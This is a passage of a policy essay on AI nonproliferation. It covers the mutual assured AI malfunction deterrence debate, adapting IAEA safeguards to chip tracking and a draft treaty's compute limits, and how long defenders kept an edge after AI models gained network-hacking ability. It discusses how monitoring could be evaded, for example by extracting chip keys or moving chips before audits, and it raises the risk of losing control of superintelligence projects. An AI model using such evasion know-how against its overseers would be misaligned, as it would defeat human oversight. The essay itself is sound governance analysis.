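A country that runs open-weight models, as Singapore does with a national model built on Qwen, has a breakout time of zero for anything those models can already do. It may also be close to other capabilities, because further training can add them at much less cost than training a new model. Moonshot's work on Kimi K3 added hacking capability this way. A government that counts latent states therefore learns little about who could build a dangerous model through further training.

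### Whether there is a line to be near

Horowitz and Kahn raise a more basic objection to the idea of an AI threshold. They argue that the strategic value of nuclear weapons is binary, because even an old and crude bomb changes a state's position in the world. AI is more like aircraft carriers, engines or electricity, whose value depends on how well they work and how many a state has. A slightly worse model gives a state a slightly smaller advantage, so there is no threshold for the state to be near.

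North Korea illustrates the nuclear half of this argument. The political scientist James Fearon points out in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that North Korea's economy is minuscule compared with that of the United States, China or South Korea, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. The United States has thousands more warheads, but they have not given it any noticeable ability to make North Korea disarm.

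The objection is persuasive for states competing with each other using today's AI. It is weaker for terrorism, where a model may become dangerous once it can guide a novice through every step of making a pathogen. A government could reasonably ask how close a group is to having such a model, even if no single test score shows when a model has become that capable.

Horowitz and Kahn also allow for one exception between states. A future breakthrough in superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, might give its creator a lasting advantage, though they call the concept ambiguous and unproven. Hendrycks and colleagues think such a breakthrough could come from fully automated AI research, which they call an intelligence recursion because each generation of AI would design the next.

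Automating AI research could turn a small lead into a large one. Suppose automation makes research ten times faster, and one state achieves it three months before another. In those three months, the leader would make 30 months of progress at the old rate, roughly the gap between the best models of mid-2024 and those of December 2026. The start of automated research would then be a threshold worth monitoring.

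That line would resemble the nuclear one only if research sped up dramatically, even though experiments still need chips and time, and if the resulting lead could overcome a rival's nuclear weapons. Fearon doubts that the lead could do this. To end nuclear deterrence, a state would need either to destroy nearly all of a rival's weapons in a first strike or to build a nearly perfect defense. Both involve thousands of steps that nobody can test together beforehand, and the rival can respond with decoys, submarines and other ways to deliver a bomb. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, also doubts the speedup. He expects superintelligence to come in many small steps and at different times in different fields, since new discoveries still need validation and new products still have to be made.

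Leaders may act as if there were such a line even if Fearon and Mazarr are right. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends on what governments believe AI can do, and advises a leading state not to oversell AI's military potential.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues base a theory of deterrence on such beliefs. They expect that if one state tries to dominate the others through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project, because they would be subjugated if it succeeded and might face catastrophe if the developer lost control. The sabotage could range from covert interference to open attacks on data centers. Each state would know this and hold back. Hendrycks and colleagues call this arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which neither side launches a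 nuclear attack because the other could still destroy it in return.

The theory is partly a prediction and partly a recommendation. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to threaten sabotage anyway, and think governments can make the resulting standoff safer by explaining what they would respond to, agreeing on how escalation would proceed, and letting each other verify how their data centers are used. They also recommend placing data centers far from cities.

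*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) acknowledges that MAIM is closer to the attacks on Iran than to MAD. Under MAD, a state retaliates after an attack, whereas under MAIM it acts before its rival finishes building superintelligence, so it needs to recognize when the rival is getting close. For years, inspectors could report how much uranium Iran had and how highly enriched it was. There is no comparable measure of how close an AI project is to superintelligence.

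MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that fully automated AI research is a poor red line. It comes so late that a rival may have little time to respond, and a company can approach it gradually, giving AI a little more of the research each month without any single step that would justify an attack. Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* makes a similar point by contrasting AI development with nuclear war, in which a missile launch is unmistakable.

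Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from automated research to superintelligence at months to years, which leaves time to act. They add that deterrence can work without a precise line. The United States has never said exactly how destructive a cyberattack on its power grid would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, yet no one has taken the grid down. This comparison answers only part of the objection, because everyone would know that a blackout had happened, while a rival might not know that a company had automated its research.

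Jason Ross Arnold develops that problem in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Spies and satellites can track chips and data centers, but much of AI progress comes from better algorithms and data, which are harder to observe. The United States could mistake a Chinese cloud-computing program for an attempt to build superintelligence and attack it, or miss a real attempt because it used fewer chips than expected. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from the race itself, and that MAIM would reduce them by giving states a reason to accept inspection. MIRI considers this argument circular, because states would need inspection to know when to threaten sabotage, and would need the threat to obtain inspection.

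Critics also doubt that sabotage would stop a determined state. A developer can rebuild a damaged data center or resume training from a saved copy of the model. A MIRI author reports that in exercises simulating an AI race, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed but never halted them. In an earlier RAND critique, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr pointed out that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is destroyed, so the threat of sabotage gives it little reason to stop.

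Hendrycks and Khoja respond that delay is useful in itself. Sabotage would raise the cost of racing, and the threat of it could push a developer toward methods that alarm its rivals less. If the developer instead fortified its data centers and refused to negotiate, its rivals would learn something about its intentions. This is a good defense of sabotage as a way to slow a race, but it makes the comparison with MAD much weaker, because MAD deters through the threat of devastating retaliation.

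Limited effectiveness also makes escalation more likely, since a state whose first attempts fail may try more destructive ones. Mazarr thinks neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of relevant targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. He fears a "hair-trigger" standoff in which each side watches the other for signs of a breakthrough and may start a war over a mistake. He wants both countries to promise not to attack each other's AI projects and to make their own harder to disrupt. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also favor resilience in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk*. Hendrycks and colleagues instead want each side's projects to remain vulnerable, because the standoff they describe depends on it.

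*Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney's review of the debate, estimates about a 25 percent chance that MAIM will delay American AI development by at least six months. This figure is the product of three estimates: a 70 percent chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to disempower it, a 60 percent chance that it will then carry out effective sabotage, and a 60 percent chance that the United States will then back down. These are one analyst's judgments, but they show how a theory can be plausible at every step and still probably fail.

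MIRI proposes drawing the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centers, which outsiders can observe more easily. States would have to agree to give up some of AI's benefits before anyone had built the system they feared.

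## Safeguards and inspection: what could be counted and checked

Outsiders could estimate Iran's breakout time because IAEA inspectors had been weighing and sampling its uranium for years. Most plans for inspecting AI development borrow the steps of these safeguards.

### How the IAEA accounts for nuclear material

A state under full safeguards begins by declaring all its nuclear material and describing the plants that hold it. Plant operators record everything that enters or leaves and periodically take a physical inventory. Inspectors then compare the two and calculate the "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

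MUF = opening inventory + receipts − shipments − closing inventory.

If a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 300, ships 350 and has 447 at the end, 3 kilograms are missing. Some discrepancy is normal, because material sticks in pipes and instruments are imperfect. Inspectors therefore ask whether the gap is larger than measurement error can explain. They check the operator's figures by counting containers, weighing some of them, measuring radiation and taking samples.

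Between visits, cameras record who moves material, and seals show whether anyone has opened a container, though they cannot keep it shut. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites agency figures of more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals around the world.

The IAEA also defines how large a loss matters. One "significant quantity", the amount it counts as enough for a first bomb, is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium or 8 kilograms of plutonium. How quickly the agency aims to detect such a loss depends on how long a state would need to turn the material into a weapon. The standard goal is to detect it within one month for separated plutonium and fresh highly enriched uranium, three months for plutonium still in spent fuel, and a year for natural or low-enriched uranium.

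Accounting is weakest at the largest plants. Japan's reprocessing plant at Rokkasho has a design capacity of about 8 tons of plutonium a year, so a measurement error of 1 percent would be 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. The agency has to rely more on cameras, sensors and constant inspection at such a plant.

Accounting also cannot reveal material that a state never declared. Before 1991, inspectors regularly visited Iraq's Tuwaitha nuclear center and found the declared material in order, while Iraq pursued enrichment in other buildings there and at secret sites. In 1997 the IAEA approved the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement under which states report on more of their nuclear industry, including uranium mines and centrifuge factories. It also lets inspectors visit undeclared locations at 24 hours' notice and take swabs that can reveal microscopic particles of enriched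 uranium.

### The same steps for chips

Counting chips is easier than measuring plutonium because chips are separate objects, can carry serial numbers and do not collect in pipes as plutonium does. But knowing where a chip is does not show what it has been used for. Inspectors can swab the equipment at an enrichment plant to learn how highly the operator has enriched uranium, but a chip that has trained a forbidden model carries no comparable residue.

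| Nuclear safeguard | AI counterpart | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration of material and plants | Register of chips and data centers | Proposal; governments have partial records, such as export licenses |
| Material accounts | Records of what each cluster computed | Cloud companies keep billing records, but no international body checks them |
| Seals and cameras | Cameras in data centers, secure meters inside chips | Cameras are available; secure meters lack a working prototype |
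| Tracking of shipments | Chips that prove their location | Apparently feasible; part of a pending US bill |
| Routine inspection | Visits to declared data centers | US officials check some exported goods abroad; no treaty provides for visits |
| Access to undeclared sites | Short-notice inspections and interviews | Proposal |

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates the readiness of 20 such tools. Billing records are among the most mature, because cloud companies already log which chips a customer uses and for how long. Software can also distinguish AI training from other work by its power use and network traffic. It was 95 percent accurate across ten model designs when operators cooperated, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work.

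Software that identified forbidden training runs with 95 percent accuracy would still produce many false alarms. Suppose one job in a thousand is a forbidden training run, and the software misjudges 5 percent of both forbidden and permitted jobs. It would flag more than 50 innocent jobs for every real violation it caught. Inspectors could use the flags to decide where to look, but not as proof of a violation.

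Location checks rely on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the answer returns within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers away. A smuggler can delay the answer but cannot make the signal travel faster. The method fails if someone extracts the key and answers from a device in the permitted country. If a chip stops answering, the method cannot show where it went.

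The Chip Security Act, a US bill introduced in May 2025, could require these checks. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. That version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism for exported AI chips. Location signals are one option, but the department could accept periodic on-site audits instead. Rehman objects that unless audits are random or at very short notice, the owner can move chips before the auditors arrive.

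The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia is a member of the association, but Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor of the bill, says company representatives privately told him Nvidia could meet the requirements (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests to confirm his account.

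In July, congressional supporters moved to add this bill and two others on chip exports to the annual defense bill. Beijing denounced the measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the plan on December 3 (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). He was the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). As of December 4, Congress had not released the final text, so chip location checks were not yet legally required.

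If it becomes law, the act would help the United States enforce its own export controls, but it would not create safeguards in the IAEA's sense, because foreign governments would learn nothing from it about American data centers. A rival that wants reassurance about American AI projects would need an agreement that also covers the United States.

### Belfield's agency and Secure Chips Agreement

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes two linked institutions. An International AI Agency would set safety standards, monitor compliance and help countries share AI's benefits, much as the IAEA does for nuclear energy. A Secure Chips Agreement would work like the NPT's export rules. Its members would refuse to sell large quantities of advanced chips to any country the agency had not found compliant.

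Both institutions would develop in stages. Government AI safety institutes would first test models and agree on common methods. The agency would then compare companies' conduct with their published commitments, try out remote monitoring, and only later inspect data centers. Belfield points out that the IAEA also began modestly. Its early rules covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and it had no model agreement for comprehensive inspections until the early 1970s, about thirteen years after its founding.

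The chip agreement would begin with a registry that tracks each advanced chip from factory to destruction. Belfield thinks reports from six companies would be enough to start one: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Later stages would add random audits and security features inside the chips. Because chips become outdated within a few years, a country that broke the rules would soon suffer from losing access to new ones.

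Random audits would catch large diversions but miss small ones. If 5 percent of the registered chips at a site are missing, an inspector who picks 90 chips at random from the register and looks for them has a 1 − 0.95⁹⁰, or 99 percent, chance of finding at least one missing. If 16 chips are missing from a site with 100,000, the same check has only about a 1.4 percent chance. Querying every chip electronically could detect small diversions too, provided that nobody can fake the responses.

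Belfield answers critics who call AI too intangible to inspect by pointing out that a frontier training run needs huge, visible and expensive facilities. This is a good answer for frontier training but not for finished models. Belfield admits the plan would be much less compelling if algorithms improved significantly or developers learned to train models across scattered sites.

A larger weakness is membership. Belfield expects the agency to begin with American allies and without China, because of general hostility, Chinese objections to the chip controls and fears of spying. The six-company registry would also miss chips that Huawei makes. Such an agency could harmonize rules among allies, but it could not show the American or Chinese government what the other country's developers were doing.

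### The draft treaty and its 16-chip limit

Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues at MIRI assume the opposite, that the United States and China must lead the agreement together. Their draft treaty is meant to prevent anyone from building superintelligence until developers know how to do it safely. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, while smaller ones would need no approval. The ban on further training of existing models would start at 10²³ operations.

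To enforce these limits, the treaty would require every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s to be in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would exceed the threshold by accident. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these clusters, listing the chips' serial numbers where possible, and would update the register at least every 90 days. They would report planned transfers two weeks ahead. Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors certified their destruction, so that owners could not write off working chips as scrap.

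Inspectors would monitor the declared sites continuously. They could use cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether it gives the same results. If they still could not tell what a cluster was doing, the operator would have to switch it off.

The 16-chip limit is the nearest thing in these proposals to a significant quantity. By the training-time formula, 16 H100s running for a year at 40 percent utilization can perform

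16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × (3.15 × 10⁷) ≈ 2 × 10²³ operations.

That is about two-thirds of the compute used to train GPT-3 in 2020 and a fifth of the treaty's main limit, so a hidden cluster of this size would need about five years to exceed that limit. Scher and colleagues assume less precise arithmetic and 50 percent utilization, which shortens the time to two years. Under either set of assumptions, the cluster threshold is low enough to stop someone from secretly training a large general model from scratch on one such cluster.

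The line gives much less protection against other uses. Someone with the same 16 chips could start from an open-weight model and exceed the treaty's limit on further training in about six months. That would also be enough time to train a biological model up to the reporting threshold in the 2023 American executive order. Sixteen H100s are also enough to run the 400-billion-weight model from the earlier example.

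Efficiency gains would also make the limit less effective. If algorithms improve threefold a year, then after about 18 months a hidden cluster could reach in one year a capability that would take it five years today. The draft therefore bans research that would make training general-purpose AI more efficient, as well as methods for training across scattered small clusters. It also lets officials lower the limit.

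The lower the limit, the harder it would be to find the clusters it covers. Scher and colleagues think data centers with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. The limit they propose is well below 100 chips.

At declared sites, the problem is how quickly a cluster could reach the 10²⁴ limit. The table shows how long H100 clusters of different sizes would take at 40 percent utilization.

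| H100s | Time to 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 3 days |
| 100,000 | 7 hours |

An inspector who came once a month, in line with the IAEA's strictest standard goal, could miss an entire forbidden run at a site with 10,000 chips. The draft therefore needs continuous monitoring, whereas a visit every few months can be enough for a store of sealed uranium.

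### Whether hardware can make verification manageable

Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) compares how states verified nuclear agreements with how they might check AI development that uses thousands of specialized chips. It concludes that, with enough preparation, governments could reduce the difficulties to about the level that nuclear arms control handled successfully, once inspectors had access to the hardware. To prepare, governments would first need affordable ways to check chips without exposing private data. They would also need to start a partial inspection system early, so that they could expand it quickly when they had the political will.

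Little of this preparation had happened by 2026. Ansari finds that the tools a treaty would most need, such as secure meters that count a chip's operations, are the least developed. H100s already contain counters, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and an owner could tamper with them through the chip's firmware. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues propose chips that stop working after a set number of operations in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), but they concede that such hardware is not ready.

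The extra circuitry would use few of a chip's transistors. One design that Ansari reviews would scatter 10,000 small security blocks across a chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would use at most 400 million, or half a percent of the 80 billion in an H100. Time is the greater obstacle. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, plus another four years for the new chips to spread widely. A program that began now would finish between 2032 and 2034, and by then chip manufacturing may be less concentrated and harder to control.

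Ansari suggests that a secure meter, like an IAEA seal, need not be unbreakable as long as inspectors can tell if someone has broken it. This strengthens Baker's case where data centers are declared and inspectors can examine the chips, but it doesn't help with chips they cannot find.

Because chips emit no radiation, inspectors looking for small secret clusters would have to rely mainly on sales records and informants.

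A harder objection is that the same chips can do both permitted and forbidden work. Scher and colleagues propose to separate the two by limiting the speed of the connections between chips, because training needs much faster connections than answering users' questions. That distinction has become less clear because developers now do much of the later training by having a model generate many attempts at a task and rewarding the good ones, and most of that work looks like ordinary use.

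Ordinary use of existing models may become dangerous. Scher and colleagues write that it is much easier to check whether someone is training a new model than whether an existing one is doing dangerous work. In 2025 they thought existing models could not yet do much to advance superintelligence. But AI systems now do a growing share of AI research, so an inspector would increasingly need to know what models were working on, as well as whether anyone was training a new one.

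Inspection can also expose secrets. An IAEA inspector can weigh a country's plutonium without learning how to design a bomb. Under the draft treaty, American and Chinese inspectors would review the code and data for any training run above 10²² operations. They could not remove storage devices, but they might remember a valuable method. Belfield recalls that in the 1990s American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention for fear of losing trade secrets. Belfield would limit visits to the largest clusters and have inspectors examine randomly chosen chips for tampering. These inspections would protect secrets better but reveal less about what the chips have computed.

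Baker's conclusion therefore holds best for large training runs at known sites. Governments could begin checking these runs with resident inspectors and existing equipment, and secure chips would later make the checks less intrusive. Better hardware would not solve the problem of small hidden clusters, which becomes more serious as training gets cheaper.

### Checking companies and their staff

Inspectors could instead watch the companies that build frontier models, which are few and publicly known. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. American nuclear regulation offers a precedent. Since 1978, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant in the country. These inspectors check safety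 rather than diversion, but their presence shows that private companies can operate with government inspectors permanently on site.

Scher's 2026 paper on research restrictions lists 28 ways to check compliance and proposes similar auditors for AI companies. Companies could register their research plans in advance. To protect trade secrets, AI tools could scan the companies' code and report only suspected violations. Several employees from different divisions could regularly sign statements that the company was doing no forbidden work. Inspectors could interview researchers, as they can interview plant staff under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

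These methods can reveal what a chip count cannot, such as what a team is trying to build or whether it has found a more efficient way to train models. They also depend less on how many chips a project uses. But they are more intrusive, because they monitor people's work and conversations. They also require governments to know which organizations to watch, so they would miss someone who downloads an open-weight model and works alone.

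Whistleblowers could help expose undeclared projects. Scher suggests rewards modeled on those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. If each of 200 people on a secret project had an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year would be 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87 percent. The real chance could be far lower, because a government would choose loyal staff and threaten them with prison. Scher also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

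Governments may hesitate to use even strong inspection powers. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, and that state cannot refuse. No member has ever used this right.

Automation will make staff a less useful source of information. A secret project that used AI systems for most of its research would employ fewer people who could report it. Governments would face fewer legal and moral objections to monitoring these systems than to monitoring people, but the systems are easy to copy and harder to find than people.

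## Delay and resilience in place of lasting denial

If inspectors cannot find small clusters and nobody can recall published weights, governments can at best postpone the spread of a dangerous ability. Many critics of AI nonproliferation accept restrictions as a way to delay that spread. Horowitz and Kahn grant that export controls give a country time before its competitors catch up, and think the policy question is how to use that time. Nouri (2025), in *To defend against malicious AI*, would keep chip controls and company safeguards but add AI systems that detect attacks, for example by comparing every order for synthetic DNA with known pathogens.

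### The adaptation buffer

Toner's adaptation buffer usually begins when a frontier model shows a dangerous ability and ends when a model that anyone can get has the same ability. During that time people know what attackers will soon be able to do, and can prepare for it. The buffer's length depends on how quickly other developers catch up and on whether they publish their models' weights.

Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. The first is to delay its end with limited restrictions, such as a staged release in which a developer gives a model to testers and selected defenders, then to customers under safeguards, and publishes the weights much later or never. The second is to start it earlier through better forecasting, for example with uplift trials like Anthropic's tests with biologists. In 2025 OpenAI reported that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create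 known biological threats, and Toner concluded that the buffer for that ability had already begun.

Toner suggests some ways to use the time gained by delay, though she says she is not an expert in cybersecurity or pandemic preparedness. To prepare for cyberattacks, governments could help power and water companies rework their security, reward developers for building new AI abilities into defensive software before attackers get them, and plan for recovery from a major attack. To prepare for pandemics, they could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment, expand disease monitoring, and invest in vaccines and antivirals that work against many pathogens. Much of this does not involve AI. Toner doubts that defenders can rely only on having a better model than the attackers, though she expects that to help in some cases.

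Toner also says the strategy could fail if progress is so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and political upheaval. It could also fail if someone discovers a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, or if infrastructure companies prove very hard to reform. She does not apply the argument to loss of control, because societies have long experience adapting to criminals' use of new tools but none adapting to machines more capable than people.

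### How long the buffer for hacking lasted

Anthropic's restriction of Claude Mythos Preview was close to a trial of this idea. On April 7, 2026, the company announced the model and gave selected defenders access through Project Glasswing. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview and later models on simulated company networks called cyber ranges. One of these, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps to complete, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

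| Date in 2026 | Model | Result | Days since April 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Mythos Preview, for selected partners | Completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts; a newer version did so in 6 | 0 |
| April 30 | GPT-5.5, closed (date of AISI's report) | Completed it in 2 of 10 | 23 |
| July 27 | Kimi K3, open weights | Completed it in 1 of 10 | 111 |
| Late August | GLM-5.3, open weights | Level with Mythos 5 at reproducing known flaws, well behind at exploiting them | About 140 |
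| November 4 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, open weights | Level with Mythos 5 on three newer ranges | 211 |

A comparable closed model took about three weeks to appear. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that the head start promised to defenders was disappearing faster than expected. GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher than Mythos Preview on AISI's expert-level tasks, at 71.4 percent against 68.6, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Mythos Preview kept its lead in writing exploits for longer, but OpenAI had roughly closed that gap too by August. The Chinese developer Z.ai published ExploitBench scores of 76.5 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 78.0 for Mythos 5 (news.baeke.info, 2026). Because OpenAI could still filter requests and close accounts, the arrival of open weights better marks the end of the defenders' buffer.

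That date depends on what counts as comparable. Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones once, but *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. (CAISI is the American government's AI testing center.) Kimi K3 also failed to gain full control with any of ExploitBench's 41 flaws, while the best models succeeded with 20 on average. GLM-5.3, from Z.ai, scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, just above Mythos 5, but only 54.4 percent on ExploitBench.

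Kimi K3.1 Pro is a much closer match. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls it the first open-weight model to reach Mythos 5's level. AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts on one of the new ranges, compared with 2 for Mythos 5, and refused none of the tasks. AISI compared Kimi with Mythos 5, the June model, and not with Mythos Preview. If Mythos 5 is at least as capable at hacking as Mythos Preview, the buffer lasted no more than about seven months.

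The delay may have ended sooner. Tsarimi (2026) reports in *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is Now Our Best Hacking Model* that by September 16 this open model had broken into all 11 vulnerable targets in a security company's test, for a total of $4.65, though it used the planned route on only six. Constantin reports that DeepSeek's model scored 85.7 percent on Moonshot's own test of exploiting software, compared with 81 percent for Kimi K3.1 Pro. These results do not contradict AISI's, because exploiting one flaw is a narrower skill than taking over a network.

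The buffer for hacking therefore lasted between three and a half and seven months, and the longer figure is better supported. Its length was also fairly predictable. Hedlin cites a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July. Counted from April 7, a lag of that length would end between August 7 and November 7, and Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4. AISI had warned, however, that its estimate could not show whether open models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview had made.

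Another buffer had begun by then. In early December, *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten AISI's hardest range, which neither Mythos 5 nor Kimi K3.1 Pro could finish. Defenders still working on the flaws from spring must also prepare for what these models can do.

At least one Chinese developer has tried staged release too. On August 14 Z.ai said it would withhold the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while giving selected security partners access, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, told the reporters Baptista and Chen that he knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly justifying such a delay on safety grounds.

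### What defenders fixed in that time

Companies that repaired their own software made the most visible progress. Anthropic's May 22 update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. Other companies used Claude Opus 4.7, which anyone could buy, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, so much of the repair work did not need the restricted model.

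The surge in public disclosures that Epoch AI had found in May continued in June, when the 21 organizations it tracks disclosed more than three and a half times as many serious flaws as in any month before Mythos Preview. Companies often disclose a flaw when they release the fix, so many of these were probably fixed.

Open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, did much worse. The May figures in the table are from Anthropic's public count as Openwall (2026) recorded it, and the November figures are from Anthropic's (2026) update of that count.

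| Flaws in open-source projects | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Over those 164 days, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. Two days before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out, the backlog was three times as large as in May. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. A patch protects only the users who install it, and publishing one can show attackers where the flaw was.

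The backlog overstates the danger somewhat. It includes minor flaws, findings from other Claude models, and more than 3,000 reports that no outside firm had checked. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude called 91.5 percent serious and the maintainers only 51.3 percent. Garrity also found that Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patched flaws while its detailed ledger showed 202. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) had complained in June that the company was asking people to trust data it would not release.

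Well-staffed companies could thus make large repairs in a few months, but volunteers could not. Anthropic later extended the program to about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. But more access mostly helps find flaws, and there were too few people to check and fix them.

### Resilience and extraordinary intervention

Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan emphasize this kind of work even more in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They define resilience as a system's capacity to withstand and adapt to harm. They were answering the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI's emergent dangers justify "extraordinary" rules on what companies may sell.

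Kapoor and Narayanan use three criteria to judge how extraordinary an intervention is: whether it restricts people because of harms that nobody has yet demonstrated, especially where a less restrictive remedy exists; whether the burden falls on people other than those who would do the harm; and whether the government bypasses its normal procedures. The more of these features an intervention has, the stronger its justification must be. Commerce Secretary Lutnick's June order against Anthropic's models has all three, since it rested on a predicted risk, cut off harmless customers, and took effect by private letter without public comment. Project Glasswing involved no government compulsion. Kapoor and Narayanan regard chip controls as a modest intervention, and think voluntary testing before release could usefully give defenders more time.

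Their main evidence is the history of computer security. Programs called fuzzers, which feed software huge numbers of unusual inputs until something breaks, have long found flaws on a scale no person could match. Anyone can download them, yet they became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. The precedent is encouraging but incomplete, because a fuzzer typically finds only a crash, which a skilled person must then turn into an attack, whereas Mythos Preview could also write the exploit.

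The proposal for biology is to intervene at the later steps of an attack by screening DNA orders, tracking dangerous materials and paying experts to look for gaps. This is still a form of denial, but it applies to physical goods that an attacker has to obtain, which makes it closer to nuclear control than any restriction on model weights is.

Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments have invested little in resilience. Resilience requires new laws, funding and cooperation among many agencies, while a president acting alone can restrict a company. In *Unleashing AI for Peace*, Pan and Cheng (2025) suggest raising money through a tax on AI products, based on how much each could contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The revenue would pay for detection and security, and companies that build protective tools would receive credits. The tax would also discourage developers from publishing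 the most dangerous models. But it requires a fair measure of each model's danger, and companies in countries outside the scheme could ignore it. For such cases, Pan and Cheng propose tariffs and moderate export controls, which would bring back some of the tools they hoped to replace.

### Standards bodies for aviation and medicines

Horowitz and Kahn would start from institutions that manage the safe use of technologies already widely available. They name the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the International Telecommunication Union, the US Food and Drug Administration and the law of the sea. ICAO sets safety standards that member governments write into their own laws, and it audits how well those governments enforce them. It cannot ground an airline, but the United States refuses new routes to airlines from countries whose oversight falls short of its standards. AI standards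 could work similarly if large markets admitted only models that met them.

The FDA is a more awkward example for critics of restriction. A company may not sell a new drug in the United States until it has shown in trials that the drug is safe and effective. The equivalent for AI would be compulsory approval before release. Kapoor and Narayanan would probably call that extraordinary, and it is much stricter than the voluntary testing that the White House set up in June 2026.

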